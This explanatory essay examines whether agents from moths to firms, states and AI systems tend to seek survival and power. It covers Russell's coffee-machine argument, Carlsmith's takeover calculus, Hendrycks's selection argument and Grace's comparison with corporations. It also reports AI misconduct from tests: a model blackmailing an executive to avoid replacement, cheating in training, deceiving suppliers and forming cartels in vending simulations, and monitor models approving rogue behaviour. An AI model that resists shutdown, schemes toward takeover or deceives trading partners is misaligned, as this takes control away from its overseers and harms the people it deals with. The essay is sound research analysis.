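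An animal that has finished breeding can still affect its relatives. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964) describes A. D. Blest's work on moths at this stage of life. Species that rely on camouflage die soon after breeding, and a bird that finds one old moth may learn to spot its relatives. Species that taste bad and have bright warning colours live longer, and a bird that attacks an old moth may learn to leave the rest alone. Whether an old moth helps its relatives by living or by dying therefore depends on what the bird would learn from it.

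### People who choose to die

Unlike the insects and spiders, which presumably do not know what their deaths achieve, people can understand a goal and decide that dying would serve it. In Baghdad in 2006, someone threw a grenade into the vehicle of an American soldier, Ross McGinnis. He was in the gunner's hatch and could have jumped out, but he covered the grenade with his body and saved the four others. In 1963 the Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức burned himself to death in Saigon to protest against the South Vietnamese government's treatment of Buddhists.

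Hamilton's rule probably helps explain why parents risk their lives for their children. Hamilton credits the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with an early version of the argument, about whether a trait that led someone to risk death for a drowning child could evolve. But a father who runs into a burning house to save his child acts out of love, a built-in motive, without calculating how closely they are related. Many parents would do the same for an adopted child. The father may still reason that going in is the only way to save her.

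Many deaths that people call sacrifices are less clear counterexamples to universal self-preservation. Most soldiers accept a risk of death rather than certain death, and some fight because their government would punish them for refusing. A martyr who expects to go to heaven may not think she is giving up her existence. R. A. Fisher suggested that a hero's prestige could help his relatives, so natural selection could favour heroism. This doesn't easily explain why people die for strangers or for a principle.

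Some psychologists explain such deaths by identity fusion, which *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* describes as a visceral sense of oneness with a group. *What Sustains Wars* describes a common test of fusion, in which people see a small circle labelled "Me" and a larger one for the group, and choose how far the two overlap. The first paper also presents a mathematical model in which costly loyalty can evolve if people cooperate more with those who have been through the same things. Its researchers surveyed groups including military veterans, football fans and twins, and found that shared dysphoric (painful) experiences produced fusion, which in turn could make people more willing to fight and die for the group.

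Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* reports six online surveys in which identity fusion predicted support for fighting and dying for a cause better than moral convictions or sacred values did. The paper acknowledges that this may be because fusion was measured better than the other two. In *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*, more than 70 percent of the campaigners were fused with their group, and the fused campaigners tended to be more willing to give their lives in hypothetical situations. Very few people have died for either side of Brexit, so fusion can't be enough by itself to make people sacrifice themselves. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports that the effect of shared suffering on fusion is not permanent.

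A study of 179 Libyan revolutionaries by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) comes closer to real sacrifice. Asked which group they felt most fused with, 45 percent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their own family, compared with 28 percent of those who had provided support. But fighting may have caused the fusion, and the researchers could interview only survivors.

### Which thing survives

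Self-preservation serves an agent's goal only when the agent would do more for that goal by living than by dying. This is usually true, and Bostrom claims only that agents would value their survival to some degree under a fairly wide range of conditions. Self-sacrifice therefore refutes the claim that every agent tries to survive, but not Bostrom's weaker claim. The same condition applies to states. East Germany, for example, ended its own existence as a state by voting to join West Germany.

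Most of the animals above also die when they have little left to contribute. A worn-out termite, a sterile bee and a male spider with poor prospects lose less by dying than a young queen would. McGinnis was 19 and gave up decades of life, which suggests that people's goals can extend further beyond themselves than we would expect from selection alone.

Human cases are the better test of whether self-preservation is universal, because we can identify the agent in advance. The monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963, for example, had a goal he understood and pursued it by dying. Something usually survives a sacrifice, such as copies of a gene, a colony or a cause. If we decide only afterwards that the survivor was the real agent, no death could ever count against the claim that agents preserve themselves. Genes and colonies also don't have goals in the sense that people do.

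Bostrom expects the question of what survives to matter more for software. A program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular one, because the others can carry on its work. Its position is much like that of a slime mould cell among identical cells. He thinks preserving final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, though it may not seem so to people, who usually value survival for itself. A copy with different goals would be of little use to the original program, however similar it was in other ways. Bostrom allows exceptions to goal preservation, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it.

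If Bostrom is right, watching such a program accept the deletion of one copy would tell us very little about whether it would resist the deletion of every copy or a change to its goals.

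## Whether the drive for power comes from intelligence or from evolution

Apart from a few AI systems, every agent examined so far either evolved or consists of people who did. If the desire to survive and dominate comes from evolution, a machine with a different history might not have it, however intelligent it is.

### The evolutionary objection

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this objection in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They rely on three premises:

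1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. People want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Intelligence helped those ancestors win social dominance, so people tend to confuse the two.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.

They conclude that AI systems will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in.

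Zador and LeCun's main evidence that animals can be intelligent without seeking dominance comes from elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight over them. If the two sexes are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone instead. Their view also fits the experiments in which people paid for useless power over a stranger, since these people seem to want power for its own sake.

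Bostrom accepts much of this. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He would expect an evolved, intelligent alien to care about food and injury, and perhaps its reputation, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about old magazine covers that show monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably never asked why a creature with a different evolutionary history would find a woman attractive.

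The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent without the evolved desire for power would have another reason to seek it. Human behavior around money suggests that it might, since nearly everyone pursues money for what it buys, although people have not had time to evolve an appetite for it.

### Russell's coffee machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, known for the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," gave a reason that does not depend on evolution. In an online exchange with LeCun and others, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person will interfere, the machine's best plan is to press the button, even though it does not fear death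 or want power.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and takes three steps to fetch, with a 1 percent chance at each step that the person switches the machine off. If the machine ignores the button, its expected value is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If it presses the button first, with no penalty, its expected value is 1. Designers could subtract 0.05 for pressing the button, which would lower that value to 0.95, so the machine would do better to leave the person alone. But if the chance of interference rose to 2 percent per step, ignoring the button would be worth only 0.98³, or about 0.94, and the machine would press it again. The penalty therefore restrains the machine only if it is larger than the expected gain from pressing the button.

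Russell's argument refutes the claim that self-preservation requires an evolved instinct. It is weaker evidence of what actual machines will do, because it assumes that the machine has a single goal, understands the off switch and can act on that knowledge.

LeCun gave five answers, according to The Next Web (2019). One was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. But on this account, the robot still has a reason to preserve itself until then. Another answer was that only very foolish designers would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives. That may be true, but employers often give people open-ended jobs, such as increasing sales, because they can't list everything they want in advance. They may want to give machines open-ended jobs for the same reason.

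An AI safety researcher writing as TurnTrout later reviewed the debate and often sided with Russell, but found the whole exchange confused. Part of the confusion is probably that LeCun and Zador were mainly discussing a built-in drive for power, whereas Russell was discussing how an agent could reason that power would help it reach its goals, so both sides could be right.

### What it means for a machine to have a goal

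The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects Russell's argument in an essay for the website Human Progress. He thinks it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal", which people understand from their experience of living things. In Boudry's account, an organism's goals all trace back to passing on its genes, which usually requires staying alive, so it has aims that persist from one situation to the next. A chess program "wants" to win only in the loose sense that it chooses moves that make checkmate more likely. It will not resist if someone unplugs it just before the winning move.

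The chess program is a weak counterexample because it represents only board positions and legal moves, so it has no way to predict or prevent a shutdown. It shows that great skill is not enough for self-preservation, but Russell had not claimed that it was. An agent also has to know that someone might stop it and have some way to prevent this.

Boudry also thinks designers should give machines conditional, temporary goals, such as doing a job only while they are running and always subject to new instructions. They could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. This rule would work in the coffee example, because pressing the button would be worth nothing and ignoring it would still be worth 0.97. The rule is harder to apply when a machine has many ways to resist, because the designers have to decide which ones count. For example, a machine that persuaded its owner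 to go home early might not break the rule as written.

Boudry has a stronger case when he says that an intelligent system need not have any overarching aim. But developers may not follow his advice about design, and training may not produce the goals they intended.

### Resources without rivals

Zador and LeCun associate the desire for dominance with competition among primates. Bostrom considers it unwarranted to infer that a machine without such competition would have little use for great wealth. An agent with no rivals could use extra matter and energy to run its mind faster and for longer, create backups, or make more of whatever it valued. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to build better defences and calculate how to manage the planet well.

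Bostrom expects that an agent with mature technology could acquire these resources with very little effort. It could build one space probe that copied itself, and the copies would gather the resources. The agent would then have reason to keep expanding even if each addition was worth very little to it.

An agent that cared less about the distant future could reach the same conclusion. Suppose it discounts future costs and benefits by 10 percent a year, and a probe costs 1 unit to launch and soon brings back 5. For a launch ten years away, it would value the return at 5/1.1¹⁰, or about 1.9, and the cost at about 0.4, so the launch would still be worthwhile.

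Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack this technology and for those that compete with others of similar power. He also suggests that an agent might avoid some technologies, as a world government might avoid tools that would help rebels. His exceptions cover every person, firm and state in the historical record, so their behavior doesn't directly test his claim. The claim depends on how much an agent's goal can benefit from more resources and on whether acquiring them would damage anything else the agent cares about.

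### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine* that his argument starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and spread more than others, and later individuals must resemble the ones they came from. AI systems appear to meet all three, since companies offer different models, customers keep some and drop others, and developers base new models on old ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

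Suppose companies use 1,000 programs, of which 100 happen to be hard to remove. Each year, the companies keep 90 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. After five years they have about 59 hard-to-remove programs and 70 others, so the hard-to-remove share has risen from 10 to 46 percent. This happened without anyone wanting it, and it didn't require any program to try to survive.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also apply to dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding. If companies in the example looked for programs that were hard to remove and kept only 40 percent of them each year, just one would be left after five years. So we can't predict which traits will spread unless we know who or what is doing the selecting.

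Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the typical biological case, offspring inherit slightly altered traits from a small number of parents, and nobody plans the result. AI developers make large changes on purpose and copy ideas from competing products. Most importantly, they decide which systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. They add that a domesticated system could still be dangerous, since armies could select for deadliness just as some breeders select for aggression.

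Competition between developers could still make them careless. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer despite competition, because passengers wanted safe flights and governments regulated the industry. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and how it works is poorly understood. But breeders didn't understand genes either, and they still selected useful plants and animals for centuries.

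The aviation example depends on customers and regulators noticing crashes. A breeder can likewise see that a dog bites, but a developer may not be able to tell that a system behaves well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich point out that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a machine like Russell's might hide its plans just to make sure it fetches the coffee. Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside in this paper, so their case for domestication doesn't rule this out.

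They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive, as feral animals do, but they do not think anyone has shown that ordinary market competition will create those conditions. Even systems that escaped human control might plan their own successors instead of leaving the result to blind selection. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives some reason to doubt their optimism, since it suggests that competition can change what developers are willing to insist on.

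### Sorting the cases by route

The evolutionary objection is about built-in motives, Russell's and Bostrom's replies are about reasoning, and Hendrycks's reply is about selection. People, institutions and organisms provide examples of all three. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case, though most cases have more than one.

| Case | Main route | Evidence for it | Other likely influences |
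| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People seeking money | Reasoning | They abandon a currency that stops buying things | A habit of gathering |
| People seeking status | Built-in motive | The desire appears across cultures and seems distinct from other wants | Reasoning about how to gain it |
| People seeking power over others | Built-in motive in a large minority | Some pay for power that brings them nothing else | Reasoning, when power serves another aim |
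| Business firms | Reasoning by owners and managers | Many owners stay small, sell up or take cash out when growth does not serve them | Selection, and managers' desire for pay and power |
| Hospitals, charities and AI developers | Reasoning | Private hospitals that could keep extra income changed their behaviour to get it | Copying, investors' demands and personal ambition |
| Public agencies | Reasoning by officials | Officials appear to rush their spending less when they can save the money | Outside politics, which largely decides survival |
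| States | Reasoning by leaders | Leaders with very different aims maintain armed forces or rely on allies | Leaders' own desire for power, and some selection |
| Animals and plants | Selection | Several plant lineages evolved tall trunks separately | Built-in motives in animals, such as hunger |

Bostrom's thesis is about agents that pursue a means because it serves their final goal, so only convergence by reasoning tests it directly. People would probably still want status even if they never sought anything as a means to something else, but they would have no reason to want banknotes.

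Selection gives only indirect support to the usefulness claim, because even if trunks had evolved separately a thousand times, that would show only that a trunk is useful for reproduction.

### One species many times over

The five or six examples of reasoning in the table are less independent than they seem, because the firms, agencies and states all act through people, who share one evolved psychology. An official who wants a larger budget and a manager who wants a larger firm may both enjoy being in charge.

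Statisticians have a similar problem when they survey many people from a single village. They can estimate how much such a sample is worth. If any two of n people resemble each other with correlation ρ, the sample tells us about as much about the average of the wider population as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations would. Suppose we want to know about possible minds in general, and any two human minds have a correlation of 0.1. A thousand people would then be worth about ten independent minds, and a million people would still be worth only about ten. The figure of 0.1 is invented, and nobody knows how to sample possible minds. But with any correlation above zero, surveying more people eventually stops helping.

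Despite this problem, the pursuit of money is reasonably good evidence about agents with different human goals. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that would never get tired, lonely or bored. Such an agent might reason about means and ends as people do but have none of the other desires that compete for a person's time.

Animals add only a little variety to the sample. The chimpanzees that worked for tokens seemed to value the tokens because they could exchange them for grapes, but chimpanzees are among our closest relatives. Plants are much more distantly related to us, but they do not reason.

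### Motives inherited from human text

Human evidence could still help predict what an AI system will do, even if it is a poor test of the thesis. Bostrom distinguishes three ways to predict a very intelligent machine's behaviour. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it from a human template, it may have inherited human motives. Bostrom's example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain, though he warns that copying or later changes could corrupt its values. If we know little about the machine's goal, we can ask which means would serve almost any goal.

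In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a different way for machines to inherit human motives. He says language models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, not to give the model a wholly new goal. Anthropic's researchers describe a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, including the assistant that users talk to.

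Amodei uses this idea against two opposing views. He attributes to LeCun the view that a machine has nowhere to get dangerous impulses from, and rejects it because tests have already found models deceiving people and cheating. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably teach machines to seek power as a means to every task, because it assumes a machine with one narrow goal, and the models he has worked with are much more complicated. But he thinks a model could acquire a power-hungry personality from what it reads, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they might achieve as one.

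If Amodei is right, the evolutionary objection has a serious gap, because a machine could acquire the motives that natural selection gave people without having evolved itself. Developers could unintentionally give it those motives just by training it on what people have written.

A well-known test shows how hard it is to tell inherited motives from reasoning. Anthropic's model Claude played an email assistant at an invented company where an executive planned to replace it. Claude found evidence that he was having an affair and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Amodei reports that other companies' models often did the same in such tests. Claude might have reasoned that it could not do its job after being replaced. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story, since the messages were full of heavy-handed hints about blackmail and colleagues mourned its shutdown like a friend's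 death. Researchers could separate the explanations by telling the model that its replacement would do the job better. An agent that cared only about the job should then accept the change, whereas one playing a desperate character might still resist.

Another of Amodei's examples supports inheritance more clearly. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training exercises that made cheating possible. After cheating anyway, the model began to behave badly in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. When Anthropic instead invited it to cheat, the other bad behaviour stopped. Cheating was presumably just as useful under either set of instructions, so the other bad behaviour seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the model's character. However, Amodei runs Anthropic, and he describes the broader theory behind this work as a hypothesis that the company's researchers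 are still testing.

If models inherit human motives, we can't assume they inherit them in the same proportions as people. People write far more about conquerors than about employees who turned down a promotion to spend their evenings at home. They have also written many stories about machines rebelling, and Amodei worries that models may learn how to behave from these stories. But human writing also contains a great deal about honesty, loyalty and self-sacrifice, and developers try to strengthen those traits in later training. We can use the human cases to decide which motives to look for in a model, but not to predict how strong they will be.

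A model that learned its motives from people also isn't an independent test of instrumental convergence. If it sought power because characters in books do, it would be no better evidence than another ambitious person. A better test would be an agent that had learned without human examples, had an unusual goal and understood that someone could switch it off.

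## Whether firms and states show what a far more capable agent would do

Boeing and Airbus routinely design and build airliners, which no single person could do. In that sense, people have lived for centuries alongside agents more capable than any individual, and none of those agents has taken over the world. In 2022 Grace used this record against the usual argument that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. When she replaced the AI systems in the argument with corporations, it led to the conclusion that corporations are likely to destroy humanity, which few people would accept.

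### Grace's argument about corporations

The rewritten argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because organisations that pursue goals are economically valuable.
2. Their goals are likely to conflict badly with human interests. Nobody can write down everything people care about, or reliably give a corporation exactly the goal they intended. A goal such as maximising revenue might work well until the company had enough influence to harm society in pursuit of it. Most goals also give a corporation a reason to control as much as it can.
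3. Corporations are more capable than any individual, so they can gain more power than individuals can, either suddenly or over many years.
4. The future is therefore likely to be very bad for humanity.

Corporations do seek power and cause harm, but people and other organisations have so far kept the damage within limits. If an argument about AI also leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it has a faulty premise or leaves something out. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much, and we can't rely on it for AI until we know what is wrong or missing.

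Grace expects her critics to reply that corporations differ from AI because they consist of people, who can restrain them, and because they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Having goals that conflict with ours and being more capable than any one person is evidently not enough.

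This is a fair demand, although the comparison isn't perfect. Most business owners do not want their firms to grow as large as possible, and shareholders often sell a company when the price is good. So corporations may have failed to take over partly because hardly any tried. Our survival is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because if a corporation had ended humanity, nobody would be alive to observe it.

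### Why corporations have stayed under control

A company needs employees to carry out its plans, and a plan to kill everyone would kill them and their families too. This need for employees protects people well against extinction but much less well against smaller harms. Tobacco companies, for example, found plenty of staff to help mislead the public about smoking. An AI system would not need willing employees if it could operate machines itself, or pay or trick people into doing small parts of the work.

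Companies are also small compared with the rest of humanity. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees, about one in every 4,000 people alive. Grace argues in the same essay that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation, not to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. She concludes that an AI system somewhat cleverer than one person would be no match for a society.

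One AI system could do the thinking of many people. Amodei expects that developers could run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people of the same ability. They would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and building work, so their advantage would be smaller on tasks that depend on the physical world.

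Conflict inside a company limits it further. Its sales staff want lower prices, its accountants want higher ones, and both may care more about their own careers than about the firm. Copies of one AI model might work together more easily. Carlsmith cautions that they might not, because each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would.

Rivals and the law restrain companies from outside, but the law does so only while somebody is strong enough to enforce it. The East India Company, a London trading firm, operated far from any government able to control it. From 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal, and by 1803 it had an army of around 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. The British government took over its territory in 1858. A modern company that raised an army would face a far stronger state almost everywhere.

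In their reply to Grace, the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it contains relatively few people, who share its aims only in part and lose a lot of effort in coordinating. AI systems could go well beyond these limits. Jenner and Treutlein argue that people will keep building more capable systems to do harder things, until some of those systems could overpower everyone else. They do not claim that the first system to surpass a human could do so. Competition makes the tasks harder still. If one party's AI is very good at winning elections, the other party needs an AI that can win against it.

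Their reply meets Grace's demand by adding a premise that is false of corporations and, if they are right, true of AI. The premise also makes the record of corporations less relevant. No company has been stronger than everyone who might oppose it, so a century of good behavior by companies would be weak evidence about how an agent in that position would act.

### Governments as the better comparison

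Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and if danger grows with power, we should look at the most powerful agents. Suppose people on another planet had never formed a group larger than a family and asked us whether large organisations were safe. Telling them only about corporations would be misleading.

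The record of governments is much worse. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of the population or more in less than four years. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions. Foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes, so restraint from outside mattered here too, but it came too late for most of the victims.

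These killings show what a powerful organisation can do when its leaders have terrible aims or don't care who dies. They are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because killing was sometimes a goal in itself, as it was when the Nazis killed Jews.

Nuclear weapons are closer to what the thesis describes. Nine governments with very different aims have built them, mainly for security, and together they have about 12,000 warheads. Each accepts some risk of a war that might end civilisation, though none wants that outcome. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A state that had automated his job would have depended on its software to recognise the error.

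Still, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, so the history of governments doesn't clearly support or undermine the argument about AI. It does show that Grace's corporations are a reassuring sample partly because stronger organisations surround them.

### When an attempt at power makes sense

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offered a framework for deciding when an agent has good reason to seize power. The agent has to make plans and act on them, and the possibility of seizing power has to occur to it. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers and use them. If these conditions hold, the agent compares its best cooperative option with its best attempt at power, and the choice depends on five things:

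- how satisfied it would be if it cooperated
- how much it wants what it would gain by succeeding
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad failure would be
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, which includes any moral scruples

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She might have a 50% chance of getting away with it. But she would have to lie and steal, and even if she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false name. If she likes her job and her friends, she probably won't try.

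Suppose, using invented numbers, that cooperation is worth 60 to an agent, taking power is worth 100, and trying and failing is worth −100. The agent's scruples subtract 20 from any attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is 100p − 100(1 − p) − 20, or 200p − 120.

| Chance of success | Value of an attempt | Value of cooperating | Better choice |
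| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −20 | 60 | Cooperate |
| 80% | 40 | 60 | Cooperate |
| 90% | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 99% | 78 | 60 | Attempt |

The agent wants the same things in every row. It behaves well while success is doubtful and changes its behaviour when success becomes easy.

Other changes would keep the agent cooperative. If its scruples subtracted 45 instead of 20, even a certain success would be worth only 55, so it would cooperate whatever its chances. The same would be true if cooperation were worth 85, because a certain success is worth only 80 with the original scruples. But a very capable agent may have many ways to take power. If the agent with strong scruples found a method it hardly objected to, and its scruples subtracted only 2, a certain success would be worth 98 and it would make the attempt.

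Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk mostly consider an agent that can take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an agent has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a method that doesn't violate its scruples. It would then try to take over even if it only slightly preferred having power to its best alternative. If takeover is even moderately difficult, anyone making the argument has to specify much more about what the agent wants.

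For an agent with a modest goal, an attempt to gain power can count as "moderately difficult" even if the risk of failure is very small. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. If it is already 99 percent sure that it has them, and a failed attempt at power would destroy them, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99 percent, even if success would remove all its doubt.

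Most firms and states have been in the situations described in the upper rows of the table. They would probably fail if they tried to dominate everyone else, failure would be disastrous, and they can get much of what they want by trading. We can therefore infer little about their scruples from their restraint.

Carlsmith's framework also suggests that an AI could be safe without having perfect motives or being unable to misbehave. People prevent theft partly by locking doors and partly by teaching children that stealing is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly if both work fairly well.

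### Whether AI systems would restrain one another

An AI system might never find takeover easy if other systems of similar ability opposed it. One reply to Jenner and Treutlein made the comparison with soldiers. In 1532 the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a much smaller modern force could presumably have done the same. But no modern soldier can take over a country alone, because the other soldiers have modern weapons too. On this view, the ability an AI needs to take over keeps rising as people and other AI systems become better at defence.

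Carlsmith partly agrees. He argues that by the time the first superintelligent system arrives, slightly weaker systems will already be improving computer security and watching for suspicious behaviour. If the leading company is only slightly ahead, its system will also have rivals elsewhere. He considers it disturbingly plausible, but far from certain, that a single system could gain an overwhelming advantage if progress is very fast.

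Amodei doubts that we can rely on this kind of balance. People vary enormously, while AI companies use broadly similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few base models. A flaw in those methods could affect most systems at once. He adds that even a few dangerous systems could do great harm if attack is easier than defence, a point Jervis made about states. The balance between people has also nearly failed at times.

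Suppose five AI systems guard a sixth, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing to stop it. If they fail independently, all five will fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in their shared training makes all of them fail at once, the risk of all five failing is at least 5 percent, which is 5,000 times higher. Adding a hundred more guards with the same flaw would not bring it below 5 percent.

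AI models used to guard other models could fail without conspiring. Carlsmith describes a case in which one company's model goes rogue, people ask another company's model for help, and that model then goes rogue for its own reasons. In a worse case, the model that should report suspicious behaviour recognises it and approves it anyway. Companies could reduce both risks by training their models differently from one another. They could also use guards with no long-term goals, such as a program that only checks code for security holes and would gain nothing from a share of control over the world.

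### Language models as shopkeepers and heads of state

Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated businesses with rivals. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with rival models and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to TechFeed, the record came from runs without competitors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly beat Opus 5 when they competed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*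 (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Claude model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often than earlier models. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated international crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw.

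These results are hard to interpret because the models were playing games under instructions. Vending-Bench 2 scores a model only on its final bank balance, and a person who plays a game ruthlessly isn't necessarily ruthless at work. A model may also suspect that the situation isn't real, or may be imitating the tycoons and Cold War leaders it has read about. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was much more restrained when there was no deadline, so the rules clearly affected what it did. A better test would give the same model the same business but tell it to treat customers fairly, and see whether it stopped lying. The agents are also less competent than the stories about cartels may suggest. In *AutoVend* (2026), four out of five models managing a network of vending machines did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

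### Institutions that need people

People might lose power even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms and states serve people partly because they need people. Voters and customers can influence these institutions deliberately, but people also have influence without asking for it, because the institutions depend on their work.

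Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have received roughly 60 percent of national income for over a century. A coffee company has to offer something people want, and people can afford it because other companies need their labour. If AI did most of the work, most of the workers' share would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. Companies might then earn more by supplying data centres than households.

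States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and human officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, which is a reason to refuse that automated police would not have.

The transition could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose customers to a faster rival, and a government might automate its army because its neighbour had done so. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take, which would make employers rely on AI sooner. Companies that profited could use their money to influence laws that might otherwise slow the transition. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain comfortable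 for a long time while their share of economic power shrank, but that in the worst case they might be unable to afford land, energy or food.

Grace's argument that employees and customers restrain companies applies only while companies need those people. Replacing staff with AI would remove one of the main differences between a corporation and the AI systems people worry about. The change would involve convergence by selection as well as by reasoning, because managers who kept people in charge could lose their jobs to managers who didn't.

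Countries that depend on oil income are the nearest existing test. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", which get much of their income from resources instead of taxes and tend to depend less on their citizens. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens generous benefits but much less political power than most rich countries do. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still is. Most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen if nearly everyone's labour lost its value, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that does not depend on citizens.

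Institutions also look after some people they do not need. Governments pay for the care of people who will never work, because voters care about them and the law requires it. Whether this would continue depends on whether voters could still make governments act on their wishes.

Kulveit and colleagues may also be wrong about how smoothly the process would run. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment share an assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. AI development needs chip factories, power stations and investors, which all depend on a working economy and a fairly stable government. If automation damaged these badly enough, AI progress could stall before people had lost most of their power, though the crisis that stopped it could itself be very harmful.
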